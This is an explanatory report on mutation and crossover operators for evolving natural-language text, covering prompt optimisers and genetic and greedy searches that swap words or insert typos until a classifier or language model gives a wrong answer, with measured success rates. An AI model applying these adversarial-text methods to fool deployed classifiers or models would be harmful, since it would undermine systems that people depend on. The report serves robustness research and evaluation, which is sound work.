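# Mutation and Crossover Operators for Evolutionary Search over Natural-Language Text

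## What are mutation and crossover when the thing being evolved is a text?

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods loosely based on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new candidates by altering or combining old ones, scores them, and discards the weaker ones. Engineers have long used it on strings of bits, lists of numbers and small computer programs. It also works on ordinary language, where a candidate might be an instruction to a language model or a film review that a sentiment classifier mislabels.

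Variation operators are the rules that make new texts from old ones, and they come in two kinds. Mutation takes one text, the parent, and returns a changed version, the offspring. Crossover, also called recombination, takes two or more parents and returns a text that draws on them.

### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an office wants a prompt that makes a language model condense incoming mail. Two colleagues write first attempts:

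- "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager"
- "List the decisions in this message. Leave out greetings."

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that would start from these two. The initial population holds N prompts, some written by people and some by a language model. The target model, whose behaviour the search is meant to improve, runs each prompt on a small set of examples with known answers, and its score is the prompt's fitness. The program then picks two parents by "roulette wheel" selection. A prompt with score sᵢ has probability sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N) of being picked, so if three prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A language model acting as the proposer crosses the two parents and mutates the result. Once there are N offspring, the program keeps the best N of the offspring and existing prompts combined, and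 repeats the loop. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best prompt.

Every part of this procedure has variants. Roulette selection only slightly favours the better of two prompts when their scores are close. If they score 0.80 and 0.70, it splits the chances 53 to 47. *Reflective Prompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues, 2025) favours the higher score more strongly when choosing which prompts survive. It weights each prompt by exp(s/0.1), where s is its score, so the same two prompts split the chances 73 to 27. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) evolves mathematics questions for training a model. An offspring always replaces its parent if it scores higher, and does so with probability exp(−d/0.1) if it scores lower by an amount d. One that scores 0.1 lower therefore replaces its parent 37% of the time, which helps the search escape dead ends. *GEPA* (2025), a prompt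 optimiser, draws its parents from the candidates that hold the best score on at least one task, rather than selecting on the average score alone, so a prompt that is mediocre overall but best on meeting requests can still be chosen.

These selection rules use only the candidates' scores, so they would work unchanged if the candidates were bridge designs. Variation is the step that has to operate on the language itself.

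### Why text is harder to vary than a bit string

Flipping any bit in a ten-bit string produces another valid ten-bit string, but editing a sentence can make it ungrammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) builds a tiny language that shows this difference exactly. A sentence consists of three two-way choices: "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". These choices give eight strings, as three bits would, and changing one choice turns any string into one of three neighbours. Only three of the eight strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge".

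Mutating one word at a time allows nine edits across the three grammatical sentences, and seven of them produce an ungrammatical string. The other two swap "The" and "A" in front of "moon emerges". Any single edit to "The moons emerge" makes it ungrammatical, and reaching it from "The moon emerges" takes two edits with an ungrammatical string in between. A search that changes one word at a time and discards ungrammatical offspring will therefore never reach "The moons emerge" from the other two sentences.

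Random edits also make most real sentences ungrammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted each by inserting one to five random tokens (words or pieces of words), deleting one to five tokens, or shuffling a window of five. For example, deleting three words turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" In a sample of 5,000 pairs of original and corrupted sentences, a language model judged 93.72% of the corrupted versions ungrammatical. This is a fair indication of what blind variation does to prose, though an operator that replaces one word with a sensible alternative should do better, because many of these edits changed several tokens at once.

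Texts also vary in length, which causes a separate problem, mostly for crossover. Two ten-bit strings line up position by position, so a program can cut both after the seventh bit and exchange the tails. The two office prompts have ten and nine words, and their seventh words, "for" and "Leave", are unrelated. Joining the first seven words of one to the last two of the other gives "Summarise this email in one sentence for out greetings."

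A small edit can also change a text's meaning a great deal. Changing "Leave out greetings" to "Leave in greetings" replaces one word and keeps the grammar intact, but it reverses the instruction. Guo and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to operators that edit each element independently and ignore the connections among them. Such edits leave a bit string valid, but they can break a sentence because it depends mostly on how its words connect.

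### Operators as probability distributions

Running a mutation twice on the same parent usually gives two different offspring, so an operator is a probability distribution over possible offspring rather than a function from text to text. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, write this as x ~ g(X), where X is the set of parents, g is the operator, and x is the offspring drawn in one run. The operator is a mutation if X contains one parent and a crossover if it contains more.

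The distribution over offspring is easy to write down for bits. If each of ten bits flips independently with probability 0.1, the chance of an unchanged copy is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and each particular string one flip away has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, about 3.9%. The distribution for a simple word-level operator is nearly as easy to write down. Suppose the operator picks one of the nine words in "List the decisions in this message. Leave out greetings." and replaces it with one of five listed alternatives, with all choices equally likely. Then 45 offspring have probability 1/45 each, and every other text has probability zero.

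When a language model proposes the offspring, nobody can write out their probability distribution. It covers practically every text the model could produce, very unevenly, and the only way to learn its shape is to sample. It also depends on the instruction, the model and the sampling settings, so changing any of these makes a different operator, even if its name in the code stays the same. Some of the probability falls on invalid offspring, meaning refusals, replies that ignore the instruction, and duplicates. For instance, *GPS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had to filter out offspring that repeated an existing prompt or had lost the slot for the input text.

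Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, extend the definition to operators with no parents. These perform fresh generation, in which the model writes a new prompt from scratch. The paper also assigns each operator a cost. This matters because classical operators need almost no computation, so a search could use huge populations and millions of trials. Operators that call a language model need far more, and populations have often shrunk to dozens or the low hundreds.

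The money buys a distribution that leans towards improvement. Brandenberger and colleagues show how much this can matter in a deliberately simple model, where a candidate is a single number and its fitness is that number. Mutation multiplies the parent by a fixed factor and adds random noise. With a factor below one, and a crossover no stronger, the best value found grows like √(2 log n) for a budget of n calls, the same rate as pure guessing. Going from a thousand calls to a million then multiplies the best value by only about 1.4. With a factor of exactly one, growth is proportional to n, and above one it is exponential. Accuracy on a task cannot exceed 100%, so nobody should expect exponential growth from a prompt optimiser. But its progress should still be sensitive to whether an operator preserves the parent's gains.

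The number of parents determines whether an operator is called mutation or crossover, but it determines little else. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), the only difference between the operators is that the model sees one existing example for mutation and two for crossover. How the model uses the examples is left open, so the offspring of a "crossover" may draw on only one parent or on neither.

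### From word swaps to language models

For this report, the history starts with *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), whose genetic algorithm replaced words with near-synonyms until a classifier's output changed. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019) used word replacement to evolve poems. It swapped a random content word for one of the same part of speech that was either related to the poem's theme or similar to the original.

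Most of the change came in 2022. In March, *GrIPS* (2022) moved from words to phrases. A parser split an instruction into phrases, and the search deleted them, swapped them, restored ones it had deleted earlier, or had a small paraphrasing model reword them. In June, Lehman, Jain and colleagues, in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), relied entirely on a language model for mutation. They evolved computer programs, using a model trained on records of human programmers' edits. In one test they planted up to five bugs in a short function and asked for a repair in a single mutation. Random mutation never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 trials, but the language model did. The five repairs help only when made together, and random mutation almost never makes the right five changes at once.

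Xu and colleagues applied genetic search to prompts that October, and their results were an early sign that the choice of operator matters. Hand-written prompts averaged 57.5% accuracy across ten language tasks. Blanking out random words and having a model fill the gaps raised the average only to 57.7%, while asking a larger model for a second sentence "that mean[s] the same thing" raised it to 61.7%.

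A timeline compiled by Meyerson and colleagues lists one evolutionary method built on a large language model in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. One of the thirteen is their own, which shows a model several parents and lets it continue the pattern. The next step was to tell the model what had gone wrong. In *GEPA*, the model reads a record of the run, with scores and feedback, before it rewrites the prompt. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) evolves sets of short rules for code-writing models, with one operator that reflects on failures, one that deletes a rule at random and one that merges. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applies *GEPA*'s selection and reflection to whole software agents, including their prompts, written skills and parts of their code. The newer operators have a weakness that the old ones lacked. When a model rewrites a text repeatedly, it tends to return to the same few forms, or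 attractors, a pattern that *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) documents in programs.

### Two uses, and whether the meaning has to survive

People run these searches either to improve a prompt or to find inputs on which a model fails. Whether offspring must keep their parent's meaning depends on how the search checks whether an answer is wrong, not only on which purpose it serves.

Suppose a film review says the acting was terrible, and a classifier correctly marks it as negative. A mutation then changes one word, and the classifier marks the review as positive. This counts as a failure only if the review is still negative. The search has no new label for the offspring, so it reuses the parent's, which is reliable only if the mutation preserved the meaning. For this reason, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives its genetic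 algorithm two objectives, a wrong classification and closeness to the original text.

A search's results can depend heavily on how strictly it keeps offspring close to the original text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the offspring of two synonym-swapping searches kept the original meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". When the researchers tightened one search's thresholds to fit human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness was therefore due to damaged sentences. They also note that offspring can keep the parent's meaning but not its label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label if the task is to tell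 modern English from Early Modern English.

Other failure searches need no such constraint. *EFSG* (2020) evolves random collections of words that a model accepts as, for example, a well-formed sentence. These collections have no meaning to preserve, so any acceptance is an error. The constraint is also unnecessary when a person or a program can check each new answer directly. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* goes further by instructing the proposer to write a structurally different question and discouraging it from merely swapping the numbers.

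When evolving a prompt that people will read and maintain, it is worth checking that its meaning still fits the task. Fitness in prompt improvement is measured accuracy, so an unconstrained search accepts any instruction that scores higher, whatever it says. "Give three bullet points" would win if it beat both office prompts. Zhuravlev and colleagues observed that even large models can reach decent scores with prompts that are partly or entirely irrelevant to the task, so the winning prompt may no longer describe the task.

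### Three measures of distance

To track changes in meaning, researchers need to measure how far an offspring is from its parent. Three measures are common, and they disagree often enough that it matters which one a researcher reports.

**Normalised edit distance** measures how much the wording of two texts differs. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1. Counting in words, the two office prompts are nine edits apart and the longer has ten words, so the distance is 0.9. Changing "Leave out greetings" to "Leave in greetings" in a nine-word prompt is one edit, so the distance is about 0.11.

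Dividing by the longer length can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. For example, going from ab to aba takes one edit over three letters, a distance of 1/3, and going from aba to ba adds another 1/3. Going directly from ab to ba takes two edits over two letters, a distance of 1, so the route through aba is shorter. Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, prove that the triangle inequality holds if one divides instead by the number of steps in the edit path, counting the letters left alone, and takes the path with the lowest ratio. The direct distance from ab to ba is then 2/3 (delete a, keep b, add a), the same as the distance through aba. The simple version is usually good enough for a single mutation, but the correction is worth making over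 a long line of descent, where one wants to compare the sum of the steps with the distance from the first text to the last.

**Embedding similarity** is meant to compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, calculated as the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which have hundreds of entries.

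Embedding similarity is fairly reliable for rewording but poor at detecting negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. One model scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94. Eight of the nine models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. That example was hand-picked, however, and in a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly identical, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports the same problem in longer sentences, where two near-identical statements had a similarity of 0.96 and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The scale also differs between models. Cao found that one model family gave at least 0.6 to sentences people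 considered unrelated, so a threshold tuned on one model is of little use on another.

**Two-way entailment** is a stricter test. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two texts as having the same meaning if each follows from the other, given the context. A classifier labels the pair "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" in each order, and the texts match only if both labels are "entailment".

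Entailment has to be adapted for prompts, because an instruction is neither true nor false and nothing strictly follows from it. One workable definition is that prompt A entails prompt B if every answer that satisfies A also satisfies B. The table shows this definition applied by hand to three offspring of "List the decisions in this message. Leave out greetings."

| Offspring | Edit distance from parent | Parent entails offspring | Offspring entails parent |
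|---|---|---|---|
| List the decisions in this message. Leave in greetings. | 0.11 | no | no |
| List the decisions in this message. | 0.33 | yes | no |
| Itemise what was decided here, omitting salutations. | 1.00 | yes | yes |

Edit distance ranks these offspring in the opposite order to how well they preserve meaning. The one that reverses an instruction is nearest to the parent, and the one that keeps the whole meaning is as far away as a text can be. In the middle row, the parent entails the offspring but not vice versa, which means that the mutation has loosened the prompt. If only the offspring entailed the parent, the mutation would have added a demand. A single similarity score would not distinguish these two cases.

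An entailment test is only as accurate as the classifier it uses. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The answers were short and factual, such as "Paris", which makes them much easier to compare than two paragraphs of instructions.

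## How do operators that change single words and characters work?

The smallest useful mutation replaces one word and copies the rest. A synonym swap might change "email" to "message" in the first office prompt, "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager". Most programs that make such swaps follow the same four steps.

### A synonym swap, step by step

The operator first chooses which word to replace. It skips words like "this" and "in", which leaves about five candidates in the office prompt. Alzantot and colleagues choose among these in proportion to how many close neighbours each has, so a word with six is three times as likely to change as a word with two.

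The operator then lists candidates, which for "email" might be "message", "letter", "emailed" and "mails". A part-of-speech check removes "emailed", because the position needs a noun. A language model that scores each candidate in context removes "mails", because "this mails" is improbable English. The part-of-speech check alone would not be enough. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) replaces verbs with dictionary synonyms and matches the tense, which turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?" Both verbs are in the past tense, but "prevailed" cannot take an object.

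Finally, the operator picks one of the remaining candidates. It can pick at random, but Alzantot and colleagues keep the four most fluent according to the language model, test each on the target model, and choose the one with the highest fitness. Each mutation is therefore a small search that takes up to four queries to the target instead of one.

The number of possible versions of a text grows exponentially with the number of words that can be swapped. A text with W replaceable words and T candidates for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With five replaceable words and four candidates for each, the office prompt has 3,124 altered versions. A text with forty such words has about 9 × 10²⁷, far too many to try.

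### Where the candidates come from

Alzantot and colleagues took their candidates from word vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. But antonyms occur in similar contexts too. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) corrects this by adjusting the vectors after training. It defines the distance between two words as 1 minus the cosine of their vectors, and minimises the sum of three penalties. Each known antonym pair adds the amount by which its distance falls short of 1, and each known synonym pair adds its distance. Each pair of original neighbours adds any increase in its distance, which helps preserve the rest of the space. For example, an antonym pair with a cosine of 0.7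 has a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.7, which falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles. After this treatment, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb, so the operator still needs its filters.

Dictionaries are a second source of replacement words. WordNet, a database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. HowNet labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) lets two words replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with three or four from WordNet or from filtered word vectors. For "pie",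 WordNet had no candidates, and the word vectors gave "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". HowNet gave "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and dozens more.

Most of these are other foods, not synonyms. Replacing "pie" with "cheese" rarely changes whether a review is favourable, so sememe-based substitution works well for testing sentiment classifiers. It works less well for prompts, because the same swap would turn a request for a pie recipe into a request for a cheese recipe.

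Masked language models, of which BERT is the best known, learn to fill gaps in sentences, which makes them a third source of replacement words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the chosen word, takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. The fillers are usually fluent, but they may not mean the same thing as the hidden word. For example, BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". In the office prompt, "paragraph" fits the gap in "in one ___ for a busy manager" as well as "sentence" does, but it changes the length of the summary.

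Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, therefore leave the word visible when BERT predicts replacements. They note that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent. BERT still does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove antonyms. Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, replace BERT with a general language model and give it both the sentence with a gap and the original word.

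Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted the kinds of words these sources supply before any filtering. They took words that an earlier search had replaced in news articles, collected 30 candidates from each source for each word, and sorted the candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
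|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column probably makes the sources look worse than they are. WordNet misses many acceptable replacements, as "pie" shows, and nobody rated those words by hand. Alzantot and colleagues also consider only the eight nearest neighbours, not 30. Even allowing for this, few of the candidates are true synonyms, so the quality of a swap depends heavily on the filters.

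An operator that takes synonyms from WordNet can still change a prompt's meaning if it ignores word senses. "Sentence" also has a legal meaning, so the office prompt could become "Summarise this email in one conviction for a busy manager". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by a WordNet-based search and found that 75.4% used a synonym from the wrong sense and 20.2% used one from the right sense. They identified the senses automatically, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

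Fluent word swaps can also damage a text differently from awkward ones. In *SLAM* (2026), BERT's first choice tended to be a common word that read well but was vaguer than the original, while WordNet's words were rarer and clumsier. A model that scores text quality lowered its scores more for the BERT versions, although BERT had also replaced more words.

### The genetic algorithm of 2018

Alzantot and colleagues built a population search around the synonym swap. They tested it on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, which was 90% accurate, and on an entailment classifier, which was 83% accurate. In each entailment pair, the search could change only the second sentence, the hypothesis. It works as follows:

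1. Apply the swap to the original text 60 times to make the first population.
2. Score each member by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label the search is aiming for. Stop if any member receives that label.
3. Copy the best member unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places by drawing pairs of parents in proportion to fitness, crossing each pair, and swapping one more word in the offspring.
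5. Return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

The crossover goes through the text word by word and takes each word from either parent with equal probability. This works because every member descends from the same text by one-for-one replacement, so their words line up, unlike those of the two office prompts. Suppose one parent has "message" in place of "email" and the other has "supervisor" in place of "manager". The offspring then has both changes, only the first, only the second, or neither, each with probability 1/4.

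The search changed the sentiment classifier's answer for 97% of 1,000 reviews, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. In one case, "terrible" became "horrific" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the classifier's answer changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60%. Repeated swaps without a population succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and replaced more words (19%). On 500 entailment pairs, the search succeeded 70% of the time. The hypotheses in those pairs averaged nine words, and the search could change at most a quarter of the words in each, which usually meant two.

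Twenty volunteers then checked the results. They judged the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated the altered reviews against the originals from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The researchers concluded that the changes were small, though 2.23 is near the middle of the scale. Retraining the classifier with 1,000 of the altered reviews did not make it harder to fool.

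### Do such swaps preserve meaning and grammar?

This search's output later received an average of 2.70 out of 5 for keeping its meaning. That score doesn't necessarily conflict with the volunteers' answers, because the questions were different and a review can stay negative while much of its content changes. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words.

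TextFooler swaps synonyms greedily, ranking the words by importance and replacing them in that order. A grammar checker found more errors after the changes than before in 50% of TextFooler's outputs, compared with 32% of the genetic search's. One film review that began "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Judges shown a mix of real reviews and TextFooler's altered ones told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

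Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that match human judgement. They asked people whether one word could replace another without changing a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine of 0.9 between the two words' vectors. They also generated examples with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

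Earlier searches used much looser limits. *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit that reimplements many of these searches, limits the squared distance to 0.5 for the genetic algorithm. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so this limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. The stricter cosine of 0.9 allows a squared distance of only 0.2. *TextAttack* also forbids changing the same word twice, which prevents a series of individually acceptable substitutions from ending far from the original word.

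These thresholds and a grammar checker sharply reduced TextFooler's success rate, from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing the sentence threshold and 11.6% for removing the grammar checker.

Chiang and Lee show that each of these filters misses some kinds of bad swap. They score how well a filter separates right-sense synonyms from bad swaps, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Word-vector similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, which is worse than random, so a stricter threshold favours swaps like "recommend" to "recommends". The grammar checker often misses these swaps too. It found an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had corrupted an average of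 4.37 verbs. The paper by Morris and colleagues opens with an example of this type, in which "films" replaces "film".

Sentence similarity separates good swaps from bad ones even less well. Antonyms and synonyms lowered it by about the same amount. Replacing ten words with random common words still left it at roughly 0.80 or above, and many searches set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. A sentence threshold therefore mainly limits how many words change. Because the scores of good and bad swaps overlap, a threshold of 0.98 must also reject some good ones. The 10.6% figure may therefore understate how often a sound synonym swap would fool the classifier.

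Loosening the filters lets more attacks succeed, but fewer of the successful ones preserve the original sentiment. Zang and colleagues relaxed the settings of Alzantot's search until its success rate against a BERT classifier on short reviews rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. The share of successes in which people still saw the original sentiment fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Sememe swaps with a different search succeeded 91.2% of the time, and 72% of those successes kept their sentiment, so a better list of candidates can help more than a looser filter.

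The task itself may also be difficult. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people swapped words by hand while watching the classifier's response. Their versions were no more natural than the best algorithms' and preserved the sentiment no better, though people needed much less computation to find them.

### Does genetic search beat greedy search?

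Yoo and colleagues tested how much the search method matters by changing it while keeping the candidates and filters fixed. Their simplest greedy method tries every allowed swap at every position, keeps the best, and repeats. They ran 15 comparisons across different classifiers, datasets and sources of candidates.

Whether the genetic algorithm beat greedy search depended on text length. On film-review sentences and entailment pairs, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in all nine comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points, but it needed about 5 to 15 times as many queries. On longer restaurant and business reviews, it had the lower success rate in five of six comparisons. With word-vector candidates and a BERT classifier, for example, it succeeded on 37.6% of the long reviews with an average of 5,098 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 39.5% with 810. Beam search,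 which keeps the best eight texts at each step where greedy search keeps one, had a lower success rate than the genetic algorithm in only one of the 15 comparisons.

Morris and colleagues found the same pattern on short reviews. Under their strict thresholds, the genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, but it used 4,432 queries while the greedy search used 27.

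These gaps are far smaller than the one between 97% and 52% in the 2018 paper. This is probably because the earlier baseline chose its positions at random, whereas a proper greedy search looks for the position where a swap helps most. The 2018 comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of a population. Yoo and colleagues also had to fix the crossover, which could combine two acceptable parents into an offspring that broke the limits. Their version checks each offspring, retries up to 20 times, and copies a parent if none succeeds.

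### Antonyms, negation and typing errors

Other small edits deliberately change the meaning or the spelling. An antonym swap follows the same steps as a synonym swap but substitutes a word with the opposite meaning. Shelar and Desell use a part-of-speech tagger to find replaceable words, pick one at random, and have a language model propose an antonym that suits the context. In the office prompt, "busy" might become "idle", and the operator must then change "a" to "an". Swapping that adjective would hardly alter a good summary. Replacing "Summarise" with "Expand" would reverse the task and leave an instruction to expand an email in one sentence. Shelar and Desell report that synonym, antonym, masked-word and negation operators did comparatively well in their toxicity tests.

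Negation inserts a word such as "not" or rewrites a phrase to the same effect. Its result depends on what it negates. "Do not summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager" could mean to write a longer summary or none, while "for a manager who is not busy" changes only the reader. Some negations barely change the meaning, such as rewriting "in one sentence" as "in no more than one sentence". *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered test questions, includes a negation rewrite that preserves meaning.

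After an ordinary negation or antonym swap, the parent's correct answer may no longer apply. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) therefore builds its negated questions with fixed rules, then checks them using a program, language models and people.

Typing errors change the spelling but usually leave the meaning recoverable. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds them by drawing the number of errors from a binomial distribution, picking that many tokens, and either doubling a letter in each or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard. An "a" can become "q", "w", "s", "z", "x" or "aa". If each of the ten words in the office prompt is one token and the error rate is 0.2, this operator makes two errors on average and returns an unchanged copy about 11% of the time.

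One result might be "Summarise this emsil in one sentence for a busy manager". It differs from its parent in one of 55 characters, and most readers would easily correct it. However, an error can by chance produce a real word, such as when "busy" becomes "bust". The recipe also leaves answer-format markers and program code unchanged, so that wrong answers result from the misspelled instructions rather than a broken format.

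### How current models respond

Synonym swaps and typing errors test whether a model's answer stays the same when it should. Recent models still make mistakes on both. *perturber* altered 1,172 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, without changing the answer options. Realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by 2.30 percentage points on average, repeated letters by 1.88, easily confused words by 0.85, and extra spaces by 0.34. Each edit was single and random. An evolutionary search keeps the most damaging edit out of many, so it should find larger effects.

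Typing errors also lower the accuracy of larger models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models with errors based on the keyboards of different languages, and accuracy dropped noticeably for both small and large models. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model at the time, lost about as much as the open models.

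Paraphrases by a language model lowered scores less in *Brittlebench* and occasionally raised them for open models. Yet *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found large losses when a language model replaced words with synonyms throughout each question. Mistral Large's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 9.4 points from 80.0%, compared with 2.0 points when only the sentence structure changed. This may be because exam questions contain technical terms with no exact synonym, so some swaps could have changed a question's meaning despite instructions to preserve it.

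*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of character, word and token edits and notes that two edits can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the model.

Antonyms and negation test the opposite ability, changing an answer when the meaning changes. Models can fail here because the altered sentence still looks familiar. *Pun Unintended* (2025) replaced "dragon" with "wyvern" in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which removes the play on "drag on". Models often still called such sentences puns, though they classified ordinary sentences without a pun correctly about 80% of the time or more.

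Negation causes similar trouble. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were almost perfect on positive statements, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. Negation did change their internal activity, but often not enough to change the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on identical content differed greatly between negation with a prefix, as in "improbable", and negation with the separate word "not". A negation operator that uses only one form would therefore miss failures that appear only with the other.

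## How does a language model serve as a mutation operator?

A language model can write a whole new text in one call, whereas a word-swap operator needs a list of candidates and several filters. The search program joins an instruction, such as "Reword this prompt without changing its meaning", to the parent, sends both to the model, and takes the reply as the offspring. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) writes this as P′ = LLM(M + P), where P′ is the offspring, P is the parent, M is the instruction, called the mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins the two strings.

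### Instruction, parent and temperature

The formula leaves out the sampling temperature, which controls how random the reply is. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z and picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "condense" scores 2 points more than "distil" as the next word. The model is then about 55 times as likely to pick "condense" at a temperature of 0.5, 7 times as likely at 1, and 2.7 times as likely at 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so repeated calls with the same instruction and parent give practically the same offspring.

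Raising the temperature makes offspring more varied but leaves more of them unusable. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) measured this on models of control software, where a mutant is a deliberately altered version used for testing. The most reliable mutants came from temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4. Higher settings gave more varied mutants, but the share that compiled fell as low as 70%, and up to 14.3% behaved exactly like the original. Prompts have no compiler, so similar failures would be harder to notice in them.

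Temperature does not turn a poor proposer into a good one, though. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) varied it from 0 to 1.3 for two models on route planning and equation discovery. Final results changed with temperature, but higher rates of local refinement went with better results throughout the range. Fernando and colleagues choose each initial proposer temperature at random between 1 and 2 rather than by hand, then add a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 at each mutation.

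### What the proposer reads

The instruction decides what kind of change the proposer attempts, but the main kinds of mutation also differ in the information they supply.

| Mutation | What the proposer reads besides the instruction |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The parent |
| Change of style | The parent and a style or role to adopt |
| Back-translation | The parent, then only its translation |
| Lamarckian reconstruction | Questions with correct worked answers |
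| Proposal from a list | Several good prompts, sometimes with their scores |
| Feedback-driven revision | The parent, the target's answers, and comments on the errors |

Three of these might change "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager" as follows:

- **Paraphrase:** "Condense this email into a single sentence for a manager with little time."
- **Back-translation through French:** "Summarise this email in a sentence for a very busy manager." The French "une phrase" can mean "one sentence" or "a sentence", so the limit on length has become a little vaguer.
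- **Feedback-driven revision**, after the target left out two deadlines: "Summarise this email in one sentence for a busy manager. Include any deadline."

Only the last offspring makes a demand that the parent did not.

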